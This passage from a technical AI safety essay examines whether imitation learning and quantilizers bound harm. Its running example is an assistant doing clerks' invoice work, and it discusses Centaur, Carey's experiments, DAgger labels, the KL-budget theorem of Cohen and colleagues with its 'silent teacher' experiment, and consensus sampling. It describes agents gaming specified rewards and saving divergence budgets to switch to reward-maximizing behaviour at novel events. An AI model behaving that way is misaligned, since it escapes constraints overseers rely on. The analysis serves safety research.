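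Psychologists face the same question when they use a model in place of a participant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by fine-tuning a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On participants held out of training, Centaur's average log loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised models of human behaviour. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the choice a person made.

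The researchers also ran Centaur on its own choices. In one gambling task, it earned about as much as people did and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In another, simulated participants showed the same mixture of learning styles as the human group. The researchers take these results as evidence that Centaur can generate human-like behaviour as well as predict it.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, disagree. Their main example is a task with two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 choices the odds swap without warning. A model that repeats the previous choice predicts an attentive participant very well. If the participant switches once in 100 choices, the model is wrong once in 99 predictions. When the model runs by itself, it never switches, so it spends half of the task on the worse option.

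Centaur showed a milder form of this fault. Fine-tuning on human choices made it better than unmodified Llama at predicting individual choices, but over 32 free runs it switched less clearly after the swap than Llama did. In some runs it kept to the option that had stopped paying, and in others it seemed to choose at random. In the gambling task that Binz and colleagues had also used, Centaur predicted choices about as well as a specialised model. In free runs, however, it did not explore more when it had more choices left, which is the human pattern the task was designed to detect. It also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

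The two groups compared different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues compared the distribution of a few summary measures, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices change over the course of the task. The reversal test has a weakness, because its reference data came from a simple learning model rather than from people, but the choice of statistic clearly matters. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) had language models imitate programs that played repeated games by fixed rules. A model that had inferred the wrong rule could still produce accurate overall frequencies of moves. DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 predicted the next move well when they saw the true history, so their errors in free play came partly from failing to keep following a rule over a long game.

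Centaur's record is consistent with the theorem about log loss. The theorem limits drift when the imitator's log loss over a whole run is close to the lowest possible, and Centaur could beat other models without being that close. People are partly unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss in a human experiment is above zero, but its exact value is unknown. If Centaur's loss of 0.44 per choice were only 0.01 above it, the excess would add up to 1 nat over 100 choices, enough for its runs to differ noticeably from human ones. A developer who sees only the average loss per step cannot tell how close the assistant is to the clerks, and has to run it through whole months of work to find out.

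## Does a bound relative to a learned imitator say anything about the human?

A quantilizer makes any outcome at most 1/q times as likely as its base distribution does, and in practice that base is an imitator. A firm that wants to know how often its assistant will do things its clerks almost never do has to account for both the imitator's drift from the clerks and the quantilizer's drift from the imitator. The combined bound is still a guarantee relative to the clerks, but it is much weaker than the factor of 1/q suggests, because selection can multiply the imitator's mistakes as well as the clerks' own.

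### Adding the two drifts

Let E be a harmful event, such as paying a fraudster, and suppose the assistant uses whole-run quantilization with the imitator as its base. Let ε be the imitator's average error on the states that clerks visit, measured by total variation distance (the share of the imitator's probability that would have to move between actions for it to match the clerks).

1. The quantilizer causes E at most 1/q times as often as the imitator does.
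2. Imagine a clerk and the imitator working through the same month, with their random choices paired to agree as often as possible. As in the bound for plain cloning, the chance that they ever differ is at most Tε.
3. If they never differ, E happens to both or to neither. If they do differ, assume the worst, which is that the imitator always causes E. The imitator's chance of E is therefore at most the clerks' chance plus Tε.

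Together these steps give

P(E under quantilizer) ≤ (P(E under clerks) + Tε) / q.

Suppose clerks cause E in one run out of a million, a run has 100 decisions, and q = 0.1. With a perfect copy of the clerks, the bound is 0.00001, or one run in 100,000. Now let ε = 0.0001, so the imitator's choice differs from the clerk's about once in 10,000 decisions. The bound becomes (0.000001 + 0.01)/0.1, or about 0.1, which is one run in ten. Almost all of this comes from the imitator, so the bound would still be 0.1 if the clerks never caused E.

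The bound doesn't depend on the imitator's probabilities in states that no clerk visits, because step 3 already counts every run that leaves the clerks' path as a disaster. For example, in the spreadsheet that mixes two years, the imitator might delete a query 5% of the time. But the run already counted as a disaster when the imitator copied last year's figure, so the deletion adds nothing to the bound. To use the bound, a designer only needs to know how often the imitator leaves the path.

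A quantilizer can reach this limit. Suppose the imitator is perfect except on the opening screen, where in 1% of runs it clicks a button that switches off payment approval for the month. No clerk ever clicks it. Averaged over 100 decisions, the imitator's error is 0.0001. If the utility estimate rewards finishing early, plans that start with this click rank highest. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of the imitator's plans, so it switches off approval in 10% of months.

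If leaving the clerks' path didn't affect estimated utility, the quantilizer would leave it in 1% of runs, as often as the imitator does. But a utility estimate is probably least reliable in states that nobody has recorded, and a quantilizer selects for runs whose utility is overestimated.

For the imitator to add no more to the bound than the clerks do, Tε would have to be one in a million, which means one different choice in 100 million decisions. If clerks always acted the same way in the same state, a developer would need about 300 million test decisions without a disagreement to be 95% confident of this. Clerks' actions vary, so the developer has to rely on log loss instead of counting disagreements. Pinsker's inequality converts excess log loss into a limit on total variation distance. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01 between whole runs of 100 decisions, the imitator's log loss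 must be within about two millionths of a nat per decision of the lowest possible value. Nobody knows that lowest value so precisely for human behaviour.

### Measuring the error over whole runs

The Hellinger distance that Foster and colleagues used for log-loss cloning gives a better figure. Sorting the runs into two groups, those with E and those without, can only reduce the squared distance D², so the square roots of the two probabilities of E differ by at most D. Hence

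√P(E under imitator) ≤ √P(E under clerks) + D.

If D² = 0.0001, D is 0.01. The square root of one in a million is 0.001, so the right-hand side is 0.011, whose square is 0.000121. Dividing by q = 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.0012 for the quantilizer, or one run in about 830. This is 120 times the figure for a perfect copy, but about 80 times lower than one run in ten.

The improvement comes from assuming a better imitator. Hellinger distance increases much more with new behaviour than with a slight change in how often the imitator does things that clerks also do. The imitator that wrongly switches off approval in 1% of runs has a D² of about 0.01, which again gives a bound of about 10%.

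Under Foster and colleagues' theorem, a developer with a million candidate policies, one of which is the clerks' own, needs about 370,000 recorded runs to be 99% sure that D² is at most 0.0001, whatever the horizon. At one run per clerk per month, 1,000 clerks would take 31 years to produce them. Reducing D² to 0.000001, so that the imitator's error no longer dominates, takes 37 million runs. If no candidate policy matches the clerks exactly, even that many may not be enough.

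A more efficient training method wouldn't remove this problem, because 370,000 recordings will probably look the same whether clerks cause a disaster once in a million runs or once in a billion. For events this rare, any guarantee has to come from assumptions about how the model generalises.

A further difficulty is that as clerks become more predictable, mistakes make up a larger share of the imitator's unusual actions, and a small q selects for unusual actions. Suppose that in some state clerks always take the same action, and the imitator gives that action a probability of 99%. The remaining 1% is entirely the imitator's error. If the utility estimate ranks those errors highest, a 0.1-quantilizer commits one of them 10% of the time.

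One proposal is to create the variety deliberately. The model would predict what a person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if some random words had just come to mind, and the quantilizer would use the spread of predictions as its base. The proposal's author concedes that every such change distorts some decisions. For example, changing the temperature gives worse answers about whether to wear a jacket.

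### Quantilizers cloned from human players

Carey's 2019 experiments show how copying error can affect a quantilizer that has only a few hundred or a few thousand recordings to learn from. In three standard tasks, he gave the agents a score that differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted | What a maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish in as few steps as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
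| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay upright and travel forwards | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball, which then bounced indefinitely |

Carey recorded himself playing Mountain Car, and he and a student volunteer played Hopper for about four hours. The pinball games came from a public collection of human Atari play. Carey tested each quantilizer with five random seeds, and only one quantilizer, in Hopper, clearly beat plain imitation.

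In Mountain Car and Hopper, a smaller q led to a higher score on the measure given to the agent, as expected. Pinball showed no clear trend, even though the games that Carey cloned for a small q had higher scores by construction. The most likely explanation is that copying error hid the effect of selection.

The Hellinger bound guarantees little with only 380 games. Even with a million candidate policies, far fewer than a deep network has, D² could be as high as 0.10. A 0.1-quantilizer's probability of using a trick that no player ever used would then be limited only to about 97%. Cloning the best 38 games directly gives the same limit, because it uses a tenth of the data. Carey's guarantee for pinball concerns the true distribution of human play, and with only 380 games it implies almost nothing about the clone.

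Carey also departed from the theory in Hopper. A separate network predicted the movement of each of the robot's three joints, and the agent carried out the average predicted movement instead of sampling one. If players push a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the average is no push, even if no player ever did that. The limit of 1/q therefore did not hold even relative to the imitator. The good result in Hopper is evidence that cloning better demonstrations produces a better player, but not evidence for the safety bound.

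### Selecting at every step, and what labels can repair

The figures so far are for a quantilizer that selects once per run. Quantilizing each action can multiply the imitator's chance of E by up to (1/q)^T instead of 1/q. The table gives the bounds for 100 decisions when clerks cause E in one run out of a million.

| Agent | Perfect copy of the clerks | Imitator with ε = 0.0001 | Imitator with D² = 0.0001 |
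|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.012% |
| Whole-run, q = 0.1 | 0.001% | 10% | 0.12% |
| Per-action, q = 0.977 | 0.001% | 10% | 0.12% |
| Per-action, q = 0.9 | 3.8% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Per-action, q = 0.1 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"No guarantee" means the bound exceeds 100%. A 0.9-quantilizer has some guarantee if its base is a perfect copy of the human, but none with either imitator, because the factor of about 38,000 also applies to the imitator's mistakes.

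A developer can repair part of this by asking clerks to label the states that the quantilizer itself reaches, as DAgger does for an imitator, and retraining on the labels. Suppose this reduces the imitator's average distance from the clerks in those states to ε. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base probability and scales it up by 1/q, so an error of ε in the base changes its action probabilities by at most ε/q. In the mixed-up spreadsheet, the imitator's error of 4.8 percentage points on "delete the query" becomes an error of 48 points in a 0.1-quantilizer.

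Over a whole run, the assistant then differs from a quantilizer built on the clerks themselves by at most Tε/q, and its chance of causing E is at most

(1/q)^T × P(E under clerks) + Tε/q.

With labels, copying errors add up across the steps instead of multiplying. At q = 0.9, the bound is 3.8% + 1.1% = 4.9%, whereas without labels there is no guarantee. At q = 0.977, labels lower the bound from 10% to about 1%.

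However, labelling does not remove the factor of (1/q)^T relative to the clerks' own behaviour. In the fraud example, the clerks' labels would only confirm how often they take each shortcut, and the 0.1-quantilizer would still take all ten. Labels would help only if the clerks' choices depended on the history. A clerk who sees that the assistant has already skipped eight checks may refuse to skip a ninth, and the developer can learn this only by showing clerks such states.

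It also takes many labels to learn small probabilities. A clerk gives one action per state, so if clerks delete the query 0.2% of the time, 1,000 labels from comparable disputes would include about two deletions. A quantilizer needs the base to be accurate for rare, high-scoring actions like these.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study a related problem, a student model learning from a teacher model. They measure error by the KL divergence of the student's runs from the teacher's, which is the right direction for a safety bound because it is large when the student does things the teacher rarely does. One of their assumptions limits how much more likely any run can be under the student than under the teacher. They point out that if only each action is limited in this way, the limit for the whole run is the product of the limits for its actions, so their guarantees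 may worsen as the horizon grows even though the horizon does not appear in the formulas.

They also found that training on the learner's own states without reweighting them can select the wrong policy. For example, a careless assistant might often produce muddled accounts, while a careful one rarely does but would handle a muddle badly. If training starts with the careless assistant, most labelled states are muddles. The careful assistant looks worse on them, so training keeps the careless one. Their counterexample has just two policies and two steps. To avoid the problem, they give a labelled state less weight when the policy being evaluated would rarely reach it.

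Learning from the student's runs can need many more runs if the teacher reveals only the probability of the action the student took, rather than its whole distribution over actions, because the student may never try the actions the teacher prefers. With the teacher's own runs, both kinds of feedback can give equally good guarantees, because the teacher's actions already show its preferences. Clerks can't report exact probabilities, so neither case matches the invoice task, but the result is a reason to keep ordinary recordings of clerks alongside their labels.

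### What an imitator cannot rule out

In the combined bound, copying error adds to the clerks' chance of harm instead of multiplying it, because an imitator may do things that clerks never do. Cohen and colleagues use this to object more generally to limiting an agent's KL divergence from an imitator, noting that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third but very far from each other.

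Suppose clerks never delete a query, and the imitator deletes one 0.5% of the time. The clerks' divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the clerks, because it sometimes deletes queries and they never do. This might not matter much at 0.5%, but an agent that deletes half of all queries diverges from the imitator by only about 2 nats, well within the limits of 10 and 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues tested.

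Their main theorem shows that an ideal Bayesian imitator cannot avoid such openings. This imitator treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the clerks behave. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the imitator then updates the weights on the recordings.

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first invoice in a new currency.
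2. For every hypothesis about the clerks, the list also contains a variant that behaves identically until the event and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward.
3. Both have made the same predictions so far, so the recordings cannot favour one over the other. The variant keeps a share of 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy.
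4. Once the event happens, at least a share of 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on maximizing reward. An agent that then starts to maximize reward diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

The limit doesn't depend on how honest the clerks are or on how many of their months the developer records. Simple events that have already been recorded no longer count as new, but other simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can therefore imitate the clerks and save its divergence budget until something new happens. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

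The theorem does not give a value for Δ. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, and a program that searches for good policies probably needs far more than that, so the theorem alone does not show that a limit of this size fails. If Δ were 100 bits, a whole-run 0.1-quantilizer could raise the probability of switching to maximizing from one in 2¹⁰⁰ to at most ten times that, which is still negligible, but a per-action 0.1-quantilizer can add 3.3 bits of divergence at every decision, so it could cover 100 bits in about 30 decisions.

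According to another of their results, limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Moving 1% of probability counts the same toward the limit whichever actions receive it, so the agent moves it all to actions that are optimal for its reward, including any the trusted person would never take. This happens even when the imitator is a perfect copy of the person.

### The silent teacher

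Cohen and colleagues ran the conversation experiment, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing, to test whether a real language model leaves openings of this kind. They first trained the agent with the standard method, a fixed penalty for each token's divergence. The agent either found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or was held back so strongly that it never learned. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total divergence budget for the conversation and that set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

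They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the agents used almost all of it to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5 preferred the untuned model's teaching to the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons, and the 10-nat agents' teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 82.3%. It also judged the untuned model's conversations more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents' in 96% of comparisons.

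The link to human behaviour rests on an estimate by Cohen and colleagues, who think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student's remarks. Since 10 nats can turn a one-in-22,000 event into a certainty, if they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of the model while being more than 10 nats from people. This is plausible, but nobody measured the human rate, and the text that Mixtral learned from may well include broken or half-empty transcripts.

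Cohen and colleagues say their experiment shows an agent steering a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, for a small one-off penalty. They acknowledge that it does not confirm their claim that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons and both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. They also accept that the ideal Bayesian imitator is unrealistic, but argue that problems which arise even for perfectly careful reasoning should worry people who build increasingly careful systems.

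One objection to this approach is that it stops working when somebody wants an AI to do something that people could not do themselves. People can recognise a good cure for malaria even if the steps towards it are unlike anything a person would try. A commenter suggested also penalising unusual behaviour in summaries of a conversation, since a silent teacher looks odd in summary even when each token looks normal. This seems promising for repeated silence, but a summary can leave out a single important error, such as a wrong bank detail.

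### Plain imitation and agreement between imitators

The theorem does not imply that a plain imitator is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. One is that acting optimally is a simpler idea than acting as a human would, so an imitator might learn to act optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from seizing control of the world to guarantee a goal. A hypothesis that people act normally in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be a clumsy explanation of the recordings.

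This is compatible with the theorem, in which the hypothesis of a switch to maximizing always keeps a small weight. A plain imitator acts on that hypothesis with roughly that probability, while an agent trained for reward can seek it out. The argument depends on the imitator being good, and because it concerns extinction, it offers little reassurance about smaller errors such as a wrongly paid invoice.

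Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree, but they leave open how to compute it in practice. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that a developer can run on existing models. It draws an output from one of several models at random, and is less likely to accept it when some of the models assign it a much lower probability than the others do. After R rejected draws it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. The developer chooses s but need not know which models are safe.

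Suppose two of three imitators delete the query 0.2% of the time and the third deletes it 5% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 1, the combined system deletes it 0.2% of the time. The method protects against one bad imitator, but not against a gap in the recordings that causes errors in all three, because its guarantee is relative to the models, not the clerks.

Kalai and colleagues state their bound for one prompt at a time, and warn that even harmless models may overlap very little. Over T decisions, the bound's factor R could grow to R^T. Keeping R = 1 avoids that growth but makes the system stop more often. If the imitators overlap enough for the assistant to answer at 99% of steps, it would stop about three times in a month of 300 decisions, and a clerk would have to take over each time.
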